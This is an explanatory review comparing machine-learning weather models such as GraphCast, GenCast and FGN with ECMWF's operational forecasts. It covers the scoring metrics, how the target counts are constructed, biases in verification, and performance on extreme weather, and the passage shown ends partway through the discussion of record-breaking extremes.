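# Forecast skill of machine-learning weather models compared with ECMWF operational forecasts

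## How is a machine-learning forecast scored against ECMWF's?

Medium-range weather forecasts cover roughly the next one to fourteen days. For decades, weather services have produced them through numerical weather prediction, which uses physics-based models to solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. In the early 2020s, research groups, many at technology companies, began to rival this method with machine-learning models, neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere.

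Developers of machine-learning weather models usually compare them with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose global forecasts have long been the standard. The two best-known results come from Google DeepMind. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *GraphCast* that their model beat ECMWF's single forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 targets. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported in *GenCast* that their model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, which became 97.2% in the published version. The meaning of these percentages depends on the score, the list of targets and what counts as the true weather.

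### ECMWF's forecasts

ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide on 137 levels and steps its physical equations forward in time. Approximate formulas represent clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. Each run needs a starting state, which ECMWF has to estimate because no instrument network observes the whole atmosphere. In a procedure called data assimilation, it combines the latest observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle to produce a best estimate, called the analysis.

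Developers compare machine-learning forecasts with two products of the IFS. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast that runs to ten days. It is the benchmark for deterministic models, which give one value for each place and time. ENS is an ensemble of 50 perturbed forecasts and an unperturbed control run, and it runs to 15 days. The perturbations alter both the starting state and the model physics, because small errors in either grow quickly in a chaotic atmosphere. The spread among the members indicates how likely different outcomes are.

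ECMWF no longer uses the name HRES. According to its *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*, the ensemble moved from an 18 km to a 9 km grid in June 2023, which made HRES and the ensemble's control run meteorologically equivalent. ECMWF removed the duplicate on 12 May 2026 and calls the remaining run the ensemble control (ECMWF, 2026). Most published comparisons use forecasts from 2018 to 2020, when HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble.

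### How a machine-learning model makes a forecast

Most of the machine-learning models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, or consistent reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF makes by running a 2016 version of the IFS over archived observations. GraphCast takes in two ERA5 states six hours apart, each with 227 values at about a million grid points, and outputs the state six hours later. Training adjusts its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error between its output and ERA5 for the same hour. Lam and colleagues trained it on data from 1979 to 2017, and late in training they scored chains of up to twelve steps, or three days. To make a forecast, the user supplies two recent analyses and feeds each output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps and under a minute on one chip. GenCast works in 12-hour steps and builds each new state by refining random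 noise, so different noise yields different ensemble members. Both models still need a starting analysis from a physics-based system.

### The scores

The standard score for a deterministic forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE). For one variable at one height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks),

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t,i,j} w_i\,(f_{tij}-o_{tij})^2}$$

where $f$ is the forecast, $o$ the value taken as true, $T$ the number of forecasts, and $I$ and $J$ the numbers of latitudes and longitudes. The weight $w_i$ reflects the area of a grid cell. Without it the poles, where a latitude-longitude grid crowds its points together, would dominate the average. Lower is better, and one error of four degrees costs as much as sixteen errors of one degree. Lam and colleagues took the square root for each forecast before averaging over time. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues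 (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, took it at the end, and found that the choice changes the result by less than 2% on average.

To compare model A with baseline B, Lam and colleagues used the RMSE skill score,

$$\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_A-\mathrm{RMSE}_B}{\mathrm{RMSE}_B}$$

so a model with an error of 0.9 degrees against a baseline's 1.0 scores −0.10, or 10% better.

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether a forecast puts the departures from normal in the right places. With $c$ as the climatological average for that place and time of year, $f'=f-c$ and $o'=o-c$, the coefficient for one date is

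$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i f'_{ij}\,o'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_i f'^2_{ij}\;\sum_{i,j} w_i o'^2_{ij}}}$$

and the published figure averages over dates. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of the climatological average counts as 0. ECMWF's rule of thumb is that below 0.6 the predicted positions of large weather systems no longer have value to a forecaster.

Ensembles need a score that takes in the whole set of members. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an observed value $y$, the unbiased version in WeatherBench 2 is

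$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}|x_m-x_n|$$

Suppose three ensemble members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the observed temperature is 21. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1 degrees, which average 5/3. The gaps between pairs of members are 2, 2 and 4. The double sum counts each gap twice, giving 16, which divided by 12 is 4/3. The score is 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3, or about 0.33 degrees. A single forecast of 20, the average of the three, would score 1, because with one member the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.

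The second term lowers the score as the members spread out, but spread also raises the first term. On average over many forecasts, the ensemble whose distribution matches that of the real outcomes gets the lowest score. The score from a single forecast is little evidence of skill. If the thermometer had shown 20, the same three members would have scored exactly zero, although two of them were wrong by two degrees.

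### Where 1,380 and 1,320 come from

A verification target is one combination of variable, height and lead time. Lam and colleagues scored five atmospheric variables (temperature, humidity, geopotential and two wind components) at 13 pressure levels, plus four surface variables. That makes 69 quantities. They checked each one every 12 hours out to ten days, at 20 lead times:

$$(5\times 13+4)\times 20=1{,}380$$

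Price and colleagues had fewer levels and a longer horizon:

$$(5\times 8+4)\times 30=1{,}320$$

GenCast's evaluation used eight levels because the public archive holds the full set of ENS members only at those levels. All eight are in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. This affects how the two percentages compare, because GraphCast's losses to HRES were disproportionately in the stratosphere, the layer above, which GenCast's count leaves out. Excluding the 100 targets at GraphCast's highest scored level raises its share of statistically significant wins from 89.9% to 96.9%.

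The targets also overlap heavily. Temperature at 500 hPa (hectopascals, the unit of pressure that meteorologists use for height) resembles temperature at 600 hPa, and an error on day five is usually still there twelve hours later. Lam and colleagues left one surface wind component out of a set of charts because it was "highly correlated" with the other, but they counted both among the 1,380 targets. Their significance tests correct for correlation between successive forecasts. The test year's 730 or so forecasts carried as much information as 16 to 501 independent ones, depending on the target. But the correction applies only within each target, so the 1,380 targets still can't be treated as separate trials.

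A share of wins also doesn't measure how large the wins are, since an error 0.5% lower counts the same as one 20% lower. Most users care mainly about the weather at the ground, but the four surface variables supply only 80 of GraphCast's 1,380 targets, under 6%, so they have little effect on its share.

### WeatherBench 2

Results are hard to compare across models when each developer picks its own test. Researchers at Google and ECMWF together built WeatherBench 2, which supplies common data, code and rules. Its main test year is 2020, with forecasts starting at 00 and 12 UTC every day. Before scoring, the code averages every forecast onto a coarse 1.5-degree grid, a standard resolution for verification at ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization, so finer models get no credit for detail that coarser models cannot represent. Rasp and colleagues found that the models' relative performance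 is consistent across scoring resolutions.

The headline scores cover eight quantities. Four are higher in the atmosphere: geopotential at 500 hPa (roughly the height of that pressure surface, about 5.5 km), temperature and wind at 850 hPa, and humidity at 700 hPa. The other four are temperature at 2 m, wind speed at 10 m, sea-level pressure and 24-hour precipitation.

Rain has its own deterministic score, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), because rain is patchy and hard to place, which makes RMSE favour a forecast of light drizzle everywhere. SEEPS classes each day as dry, light or heavy. The boundary between light and heavy follows the local climate, so that light rain is twice as common as heavy. The penalty for a wrong category depends on how often the place is dry. HRES scored best on SEEPS, but the order of the models reversed on RMSE.

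| | GraphCast paper | GenCast paper | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | HRES | ENS | HRES and ENS |
| Main test year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Start times of the machine-learning model | 06 and 18 UTC | 06 and 18 UTC | 00 and 12 UTC |
| Scoring grid | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Main scores | RMSE, ACC | CRPS | RMSE, SEEPS, CRPS |
| Rain | Left out | Left out of the main count | Included, with a warning |

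Rasp and colleagues offer the benchmark as a tool for comparing models on separate aspects of forecast quality. They do not name a winner, because users want different things from a forecast.

### Which truth, and how far ahead it looks

All three evaluations score each model against its own analysis. They compare machine-learning models trained on ERA5 with ERA5, and IFS forecasts with HRES-fc0, the set of starting states of successive HRES forecasts. If HRES were scored against ERA5, it would show an error before its forecast began, because the two analyses differ. The drawback of using separate analyses is that the models are scored against slightly different targets. For temperature at 2 m, the choice of analysis still affects the score at long lead times, probably because one analysis is systematically warmer than the other.

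A model that starts from ERA5 at 00 or 12 UTC also begins with information that no live forecast could have. ERA5 gathers observations in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC, so its state for midnight draws on observations made up to nine hours later. The operational analysis has to be ready in time for a real forecast, so it uses observations made no more than three hours later. Lam and colleagues measured the effect on GraphCast by changing its start times and found that RMSE differed by up to 5%.

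Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5, like HRES, uses observations from only three hours ahead, and scored it only at those hours. HRES runs from 06 and 18 UTC stopped at 3.75 days, so from day four onward they had to use HRES forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC. They expected this mismatch to favor HRES slightly, by less than about 2% at the longer lead times. Price and colleagues took the same approach for GenCast, which left ENS with up to two extra hours of observations.

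Rasp and colleagues kept the 00 and 12 UTC starts, partly because ENS forecasts were available only for those hours and partly because most earlier machine-learning studies had used them, but they added two checks. One is a set of IFS forecasts that ECMWF started from ERA5, so that the physics-based model also benefits from nine hours of later observations and is scored against the same data on a similar grid. These runs use the 2016 version of the IFS, however, and should be weaker than the HRES of 2020, so a machine-learning model that beats them may not beat HRES.

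The other, more telling check is to start GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's operational analysis, as a forecaster would have to. Their scores stayed very close to those of the versions started from ERA5. GraphCast had some extra training on operational data, but Pangu-Weather had none. ERA5's extra hours of observations therefore cannot explain most of these models' skill.

Other objections remain unresolved. An analysis is partly model output, which is a serious weakness for rain because ERA5 does not directly use rain measurements from sources such as radar. Weather stations would give an independent check, but they are sparse in many regions, and a single station may not represent a whole grid cell. RMSE also favors forecasts that blur out detail, and CRPS scores each point separately, so neither measures whether the values across a predicted weather map are consistent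 with one another.

The comparison also depends on whether the ECMWF forecast has been statistically corrected. Earlier studies suggest that correcting the raw output of a physics-based model can improve its CRPS by up to 20%. Machine-learning models learn part of this correction implicitly during training. Rasp and colleagues therefore consider corrected IFS forecasts the fairer comparison, but the 2023 benchmark did not include them.

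The benchmark's website has since added GenCast and newer models such as Aurora, FGN and WeatherMesh 4, according to Google Research's *FAQ*. Several of the additions start from operational conditions. The main scorecards still cover 2020, which has become an awkward test year as training sets grow. WeatherMesh 4, for example, was trained on data from both before and after 2020 (1971 to 2019 and 2021 to 2023). Lam and colleagues excluded all data after 2017 from training when they tested on 2018.

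## How often do machine-learning models beat ECMWF's forecasts?

In their developers' tests, the leading machine-learning models have beaten ECMWF's single forecast on most targets since 2022 and its ensemble since 2023, and the margins have grown with newer models. Other groups have mostly found the same, though some have found a smaller lead or none.

### From FourCastNet to GraphCast

The first neural networks for global forecasting worked on coarse grids and, according to Rasp and colleagues, did not come close to the skill of physics-based models. FourCastNet, which Pathak and colleagues released in 2022, worked on ERA5's full 0.25-degree grid, about 28 km at the equator. It used a transformer, a network design already successful with language and images, to forecast in six-hour steps. It was fast but much less accurate than the IFS. Bi, Xie and colleagues reported in *Accurate medium-range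 global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023) that its RMSE for 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead was 462.5 m²/s², against 333.7 for the IFS. These are equivalent to errors of about 47 and 34 metres in the height of the pressure surface.

The same paper introduced Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which brought the error down to 296.7, or about 30 metres. Pangu-Weather is also a transformer, but it treats height as a third dimension, which helps it learn how the layers of the atmosphere affect one another. Every forecast step adds error, so Bi and colleagues trained four versions, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them to use as few steps as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, compared with 28 for FourCastNet.

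On 2018 data, Pangu-Weather had a lower RMSE than the IFS on every variable tested at all lead times up to seven days, typically by 10%. Its forecasts were as accurate as IFS forecasts with lead times 10 to 15 hours shorter, and for humidity the difference exceeded 24 hours. The paper doesn't report the share of targets on which Pangu-Weather beat the IFS, so it has no figure to compare with GraphCast's 90.3%. Its main chart covers ten variables, none of them higher in the atmosphere than 500 hPa.

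A later comparison was less favourable. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) first evaluates three machine-learning models in ordinary weather, using 2020 forecasts over land, excluding Antarctica. GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese model, beat HRES on 2 m temperature at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three beat HRES on 10 m wind speed. The difference from the 2023 paper may come from the year or the restriction to land. The baseline may also differ, since Bi and colleagues call their IFS data ECMWF's control forecast, which in 2018 ran on a coarser grid than HRES.

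GraphCast is a graph neural network that passes information along the edges of a mesh covering the globe. Lam and colleagues built the mesh by subdividing a 20-sided solid six times, which gives 40,962 points. They kept the long edges of each coarser version so that information can cross an ocean in a few steps as well as move between neighbouring points. In the 2018 test, GraphCast's RMSE for geopotential at 500 hPa was 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES, depending on lead time. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 250 of the 252 targets reported for that model (99.2%).

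GraphCast's 90.3% depends heavily on which levels count. Its share of significant wins rises from 89.9% to 96.9% without the highest level, 50 hPa, and to 99.7% without 100 hPa as well. Each level supplies 100 targets, so the number of wins at each level follows by subtraction:

| Part of the atmosphere | Targets | Significant wins for GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hPa (about 20 km up) | 100 | 0 or 1 |
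| 100 hPa (about 16 km up) | 100 | 63 or 64 |
| The other 11 levels and the surface | 1,180 | 1,176 or 1,177 |

The ranges come from rounding in the published percentages. Nearly all of the targets on which GraphCast lost or tied are at the top two levels, which Lam and colleagues gave the least weight in training. It lost or tied on only three or four targets below those levels.

A different selection of targets could instead have lowered GraphCast's share. GraphCast predicts 37 pressure levels, including eight above the 50 hPa level that Lam and colleagues did not score. Scoring those eight would have added 800 targets. If GraphCast had won none of them, its share would have been about 57%, with no change in its forecasts of the weather near the ground.

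### The same models side by side

In WeatherBench 2, Rasp and colleagues compared these models on forecasts for 2020 and added two more, FuXi and NeuralGCM. FuXi, from Chen and colleagues, runs three transformers in sequence, for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that computes the large-scale motion of the air with a conventional solver and uses a neural network in place of the approximate formulas that physics-based models use for clouds and other small-scale processes.

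Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi and the single-forecast version of NeuralGCM scored well against HRES, and their results were similar to those in their original papers. Rasp and colleagues also found little difference in the models' relative scores between 2018 and 2020, so the choice of test year does not seem to explain the early results.

However, the machine-learning models had lower errors than the average of the 50 ENS members only for the first three to six days, after which the ENS average was best. Averaging removes the details on which the members disagree. A single forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place has errors both where the storm occurred and where it was forecast, and both raise its RMSE. An average has smaller errors in both places. The ENS average also has lower errors than HRES after about two days for pressure and temperature, and after about 12 hours for wind and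 humidity.

HRES is easy to beat on RMSE at long lead times. A model trained on squared error learns to predict something close to an average of the possible outcomes, which HRES does not do, and this explains part of the machine-learning models' lead over HRES in the second half of a ten-day forecast. ECMWF already had another product that scored better than HRES on RMSE.

The machine-learning models' scores also zigzag from one six-hour step to the next. In a forecast from midnight, the first six hours stay within one of ERA5's 12-hour observation windows, so the model only has to imitate the version of the IFS that produced ERA5. The next six hours cross into a new window and are harder to predict, because new observations have corrected the record. A good score at the shortest lead times therefore partly measures how well a model reproduces the IFS.

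Some of the worst six-day forecasts over Europe in 2020 came when physics-based and machine-learning models both did badly, for example around 19 March. On 11 August the machine-learning models did well while HRES and ENS did badly, and on some other dates the reverse happened.

NeuralGCM was the first of these models to produce an ensemble competitive with ENS. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) used ENS as the baseline because it was the best performer at most lead times, and scored 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. In WeatherBench 2, NeuralGCM's ensemble had a CRPS very similar to that of ENS for the upper-air variables, and its mean had roughly the same RMSE as the ENS mean. NeuralGCM runs on a 1.4-degree grid, far coarser than that of ENS, but scoring on a 1.5-degree grid hides this drawback.

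### GenCast and FGN against the ensemble

The simplest way to turn a deterministic model into an ensemble is to run it many times from slightly different starting states. Bi and colleagues tried this with 99 random perturbations of Pangu-Weather's starting state. Averaging the runs improved the forecasts for days five to seven, but the runs were too similar, so the ensemble was overconfident. Price and colleagues tried it with GraphCast, and the ensemble beat ENS on only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times. GraphCast smooths out uncertain details within each run, and its runs differ too little from one another.

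GenCast produces varied forecasts by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Price and colleagues trained a network to remove random noise they had added to real weather states, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and refines it in repeated passes. The result, added to the current state, gives the weather 12 hours later. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Each forecast keeps fine detail because the network draws one possible outcome at each step, rather than the average of all of them.

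Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it against ENS on 2019, using 50 members for each. In the version published in *Nature*, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS than ENS on 97.2% of the 1,320 targets. The matching GraphCast figure is 89.9%, not 90.3%, because it also counts only statistically significant improvements. The largest gains, of 10% to 30%, were mostly in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity at lower altitudes.

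The *Nature* paper reports that GenCast beat ENS on 99.6% of targets beyond 36 hours. The preprint and DeepMind's announcement, *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions* (Price and Willson, 2024), give 99.8%, a difference of three targets. Of GenCast's 1,283 wins in the published version, 1,183 came after 36 hours. That leaves 100 wins out of 132 targets (76%) in the first 36 hours, when ENS was most competitive.

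GenCast's lead was also smaller on the older score, the RMSE of the ensemble average, where it was as good as or better than ENS on 96% of targets but significantly better on only 78%. The two ensembles were about equally well calibrated, with the spread among members closely matching the typical size of the error in both.

For the published version, Price and colleagues also built a deterministic model with GenCast's architecture and ran it from perturbed starting conditions. It was better than or competitive with ENS on 82% of targets, compared with 27% for GraphCast, although the 82% uses a looser criterion, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Full GenCast beat this version on 99% of targets, so diffusion helped, but much of the improvement over the GraphCast ensemble came from other changes. One probable factor is that Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on errors up to three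 days ahead, which encourages smoothing, while the deterministic model was trained only on single 12-hour steps.

GenCast's 2019 test used ERA5 as its starting data, which a live forecast could not have done. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) instead started a version of GenCast from ECMWF's operational analyses, after extra training on those analyses, and scored both it and ENS against HRES-fc0 for the whole of 2023. They did the same for their own new model, FGN, which Google runs under the name WeatherNext 2. They also split the results at 27 June 2023, when ECMWF moved ENS to its finer grid. The table gives the share of targets on which each model had a lower CRPS than ENS, with the average improvement in brackets.

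| Model | All of 2023 | Before the ENS upgrade | After the ENS upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 96.5% (4.7%) | 97.0% (5.6%) | 95.0% (3.7%) |
| FGN | 99.3% (10.8%) | 99.5% (12.0%) | 99.2% (9.7%) |

GenCast won almost the same share of comparisons as in the 2019 test. Its average improvement over ECMWF's forecasts was under 5%, and was a third smaller after the upgrade than before. The upgrade may not explain all of that drop, because the periods before and after it also cover different seasons.

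FGN (functional generative network) produces each forecast step in one pass, whereas GenCast needs many. FGN feeds 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network, which slightly changes how the whole network behaves. The same numbers affect every point on the globe, so the changes tend to be consistent from place to place. Alet and colleagues trained four such networks separately and took 14 ensemble members from each, because differences between the networks reflect uncertainty about the model itself.

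In the 2023 test, FGN had a significantly lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. This comparison may favor FGN, because Alet and colleagues trained it directly on the CRPS, while GenCast had a different training objective. But FGN's ensemble average also had a lower RMSE on every target, by 5.8% on average, so its advantage isn't confined to the score it was trained on.

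FGN is also much larger, with about 180 million parameters in each of its four networks against 57 million in GenCast. To separate the effects, Alet and colleagues trained a single network with GenCast's size and 12-hour step. It improved on GenCast by 2.7% on average, and training it on longer sequences of steps raised the improvement to 4%. The remaining 2.5 percentage points or so of FGN's improvement came with using four larger networks and a shorter six-hour step.

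### Results published in 2026

DeepMind's researchers ran most of the tests above on their own models. Weather services have since begun a separate comparison under the World Meteorological Organization. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes this comparison, which covers 122 ten-day forecasts from 2024, started three days apart. It scores each forecast against analyses from five centres so that no model benefits from being judged only against its own centre's analysis.

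In the preliminary results for temperature at 500 hPa, the machine-learning models submitted by the Canadian, Japanese and American services, all built on GraphCast, had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF's own machine-learning model had smaller errors. A Chinese model had the smallest errors beyond day seven, but it achieved this by smoothing out details that are unpredictable that far ahead.

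A tie is a weaker result than GraphCast's wins on nearly every lower-atmosphere measure in 2018, but it concerns a single variable, and the three services started their models from their own analyses. Physics-based models from other centres all improved when they started from ECMWF's analyses, so the GraphCast models probably tied despite starting from worse analyses. The Canadian and American models' errors also fell between days three and seven when they started from ECMWF's data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues caution that both models had trained on ECMWF data and may simply work best with familiar input.

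Another 2026 study, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, also describes the models more modestly than their developers do. It calls the deterministic models trained on ERA5 "comparable" with ECMWF's control forecast, and GenCast comparable with the IFS.

GraphCast is now an old design. Microsoft's Aurora, which Bodnar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a general model of the atmosphere and oceans. Its developers trained it on varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to particular tasks, including forecasting weather, air quality and ocean waves. The weather services' comparison does not include Aurora, but McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues name it among the newer models that have reduced the weaknesses of the first generation, such as excessive smoothing.

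The most recent results are for Google's WeatherNext 3, an enlarged FGN (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). It uses hourly satellite images as well as analyses, and forecasts surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid, about as fine as that of the IFS. On 2024 forecasts, its CRPS for upper-air variables was roughly 5% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. The gains over ENS were larger. Its only regular weakness was at six hours ahead, and occasionally at twelve, when it did worse than WeatherNext 2 on some variables. This matters little in practice, because a global forecast takes about seven hours to reach its users.

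The 2024 test also compared the forecasts with measurements, not just analyses. At airport weather stations that were not in its training data, WeatherNext 3's CRPS for temperature at 2 m was up to 40% lower than that of ENS at short lead times. This is the largest gain over ENS in any of these temperature comparisons, but WeatherNext 3 had learned from thousands of other stations how local readings differ from the large-scale weather, whereas the ENS forecasts were corrected only for altitude. A weather service would normally apply a fuller statistical correction before issuing a local forecast.

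For rain, the early gains over WeatherNext 2 and ENS depended on which measurements the forecasts were checked against. They reached 60% against a satellite product that was also part of the model's training data, 30% against American radar, and 10% against rain gauges. The radar and gauge figures are better evidence because the model was not trained to predict either source.

ECMWF introduced a new version of the IFS on 12 May 2026, so Rasp, Babenko and colleagues also ran a live test from 1 July to 11 August. They mainly compared WeatherNext 3 with the ensemble version of AIFS, ECMWF's own machine-learning system, which they treated as the strongest competitor. WeatherNext 3 beat it on all upper-air variables, by about 10% on average in the first week. The test lasted only six weeks and produced no scorecard against the new physics-based ensemble (ENS). The closest substitute is the comparison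 with rain gauges, in which WeatherNext 3 came well ahead of AIFS, and AIFS did well against ENS.

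## Does the advantage hold for extreme weather and realistic physics?

In most published tests, machine-learning models match or beat physics-based models at predicting extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones. Physics-based models usually predict the intensity of the strongest storms better. For record-breaking weather, two large studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions, largely because they compared different kinds of forecast. The newest models no longer blur their forecasts as the early ones did, but they still get some of the physics wrong.

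### Why squared-error training blurs a forecast

Several outcomes $Y$ could follow from the present state of the atmosphere. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is

$$E[(Y-f)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(f-E[Y])^2$$

The first term is the spread of the outcomes, which no forecast can reduce. The second is zero only when $f$ equals the conditional mean $E[Y]$, the average of all possible outcomes. Training on squared error pushes a model towards that average. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak, broad storm covering both routes, although no such storm will occur.

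In an example of the effect on the score, the true weather across a row of ten grid cells peaks at 10 in one cell and is 0 in the other nine.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| A peak of 10, one cell off | 100 + 100 | 4.5 |
| Zero everywhere | 100 | 3.2 |
| 5 in the correct cell and 5 in its neighbour | 25 + 25 | 2.2 |

The sharp forecast predicts the right storm in almost the right place, but it scores worse than a forecast of no storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced peak counts as two errors. Even if the sharp forecast hit the correct cell half the time, its RMSE over many forecasts would be 3.2, still worse than the blurred forecast's. But the blurred forecast never exceeds 5, so it would never trigger a warning set at 8.

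*Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares a regional model trained on squared error with a version trained to keep small-scale structure. In forecasts for 2023, the sharper version generally did better on a score that tolerates small displacements, most clearly for wind. On ordinary RMSE, it was still subject to the double penalty, in which a misplaced feature counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred.

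### Lost detail and broken balances

The most detailed early criticism came from within ECMWF. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, examined Pangu-Weather's energy spectra, which measure how much a field varies at each length scale. Its forecasts had less energy than ERA5 at scales below about 500 to 700 km, although the model's grid spacing is about 28 km. Most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours. The IFS spectra barely changed with lead time and stayed close to ERA5's down to about 200 km.

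The missing detail made the forecast winds less physically realistic. Outside the tropics, the large-scale wind is close to geostrophic balance, in which the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation cancel out. The small remainder, the ageostrophic wind, is linked to rising air, and so to cloud and rain. In Pangu-Weather both parts of the wind were too weak, the ageostrophic part proportionally more so, and the mismatch grew with lead time. Bonavita also calculated vertical motion from the forecast winds and found it about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at ERA5's resolution. These wind results come from only a few days in September 2023.

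Pangu-Weather underestimated the strength of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023 much more than the IFS did. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS forecast 957 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa. Lower central pressure means a stronger cyclone, so Pangu-Weather had forecast a shallow low instead of a major typhoon.

Later results are more mixed. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both follow the reference data on geostrophic balance, a more favorable finding than Bonavita's. It also reports that purely data-driven models fail to conserve mass and energy over a ten-day forecast, while NeuralGCM, which includes a conventional solver, conserves them better. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM appeared to beat HRES on thermodynamic stability, but only because the test scored HRES against ERA5. HRES beat both models when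 it was scored against its own analysis.

Depending on its training objective, a model can wrongly lose or gain energy during a forecast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that most models trained on squared error lose energy, while FourCastNet 3, a 2025 ensemble model trained on the CRPS, gains it.

### Does blurring explain the good scores?

Bonavita left open whether smoothing was a major reason for the machine-learning models' low errors or only a contributing one. Lam and colleagues had tested this for GraphCast by blurring both its forecasts and those of HRES. They split each forecast map into patterns of different sizes and used 2017 data to find how much to weaken the patterns of each size to minimise RMSE for each variable, level and lead time. They then applied these filters to the 2018 forecasts. HRES generally needed more blurring because GraphCast's forecasts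 were already partly blurred.

After this filtering, GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, down from 90.3%, a loss of about 32 targets. Blurring therefore explains very few of GraphCast's wins, though it explains part of their margin, since the gap between the two models generally narrowed. The filters treated every location alike, so they could not keep the predictable detail along coasts and mountains while smoothing the rest. This made them less effective for temperature at 2 m, and a more flexible correction might have helped HRES further.

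The test concerns only accuracy, not how realistic GraphCast's maps are. GenCast's individual ensemble members are more realistic than those maps. Price and colleagues found that the members' energy spectra stayed close to ERA5's even 15 days ahead.

Sharp members also avoid underestimating wind speed. If one possible outcome is a 10 m/s wind from the west and another is a 10 m/s wind from the east, the average wind is zero, although the speed is 10 m/s in both cases. GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low because of this kind of averaging, whereas GenCast's had little bias.

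Price and colleagues also scored averages and maxima over circular regions from 120 to 3,828 km across, to check whether misplaced detail affected the comparison with ENS. These scores only lightly penalize a forecast that puts a storm slightly out of place. In the preprint, GenCast beat ENS on 98.1% of the targets for regional averages and 97.6% for regional maxima. The ensemble built from GraphCast beat ENS on only 7.0% of the targets for regional maxima. GenCast's lead over ENS therefore doesn't depend on the double penalty.

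A model can have a realistic energy spectrum without moving energy between scales realistically. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four machine-learning ensembles with ENS in a five-day forecast. In the real atmosphere, energy tends to pass from smaller to larger scales. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's AIFS ensemble had about the right amount of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. In GenCast and AIFS, energy built up at small scales, possibly because both models draw their random noise independently at each point. NeuralGCM reproduced the transfer better but had too little energy at small scales.

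Chen and colleagues used a single start date, 26 June 2021, and inferred the transfer from changes in the energy at each scale. They leave open how much such faults matter in a model built only to forecast the weather.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average forecast skill over all days is of little use for judging skill on rare events. To test models on weather more extreme than anything in the training period, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month in every land cell outside Antarctica. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 that went beyond these extremes. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these records are not independent events.

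On all three types of record, HRES had a lower RMSE than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times, and the gap was widest at short lead times. The machine-learning models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The machine-learning models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data, whereas physical equations do not have this limit.

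They checked two possible sources of unfairness. One was that the forecasts had been scored against different analyses as the truth. When they scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analysis, HRES-fc0, HRES still performed better.

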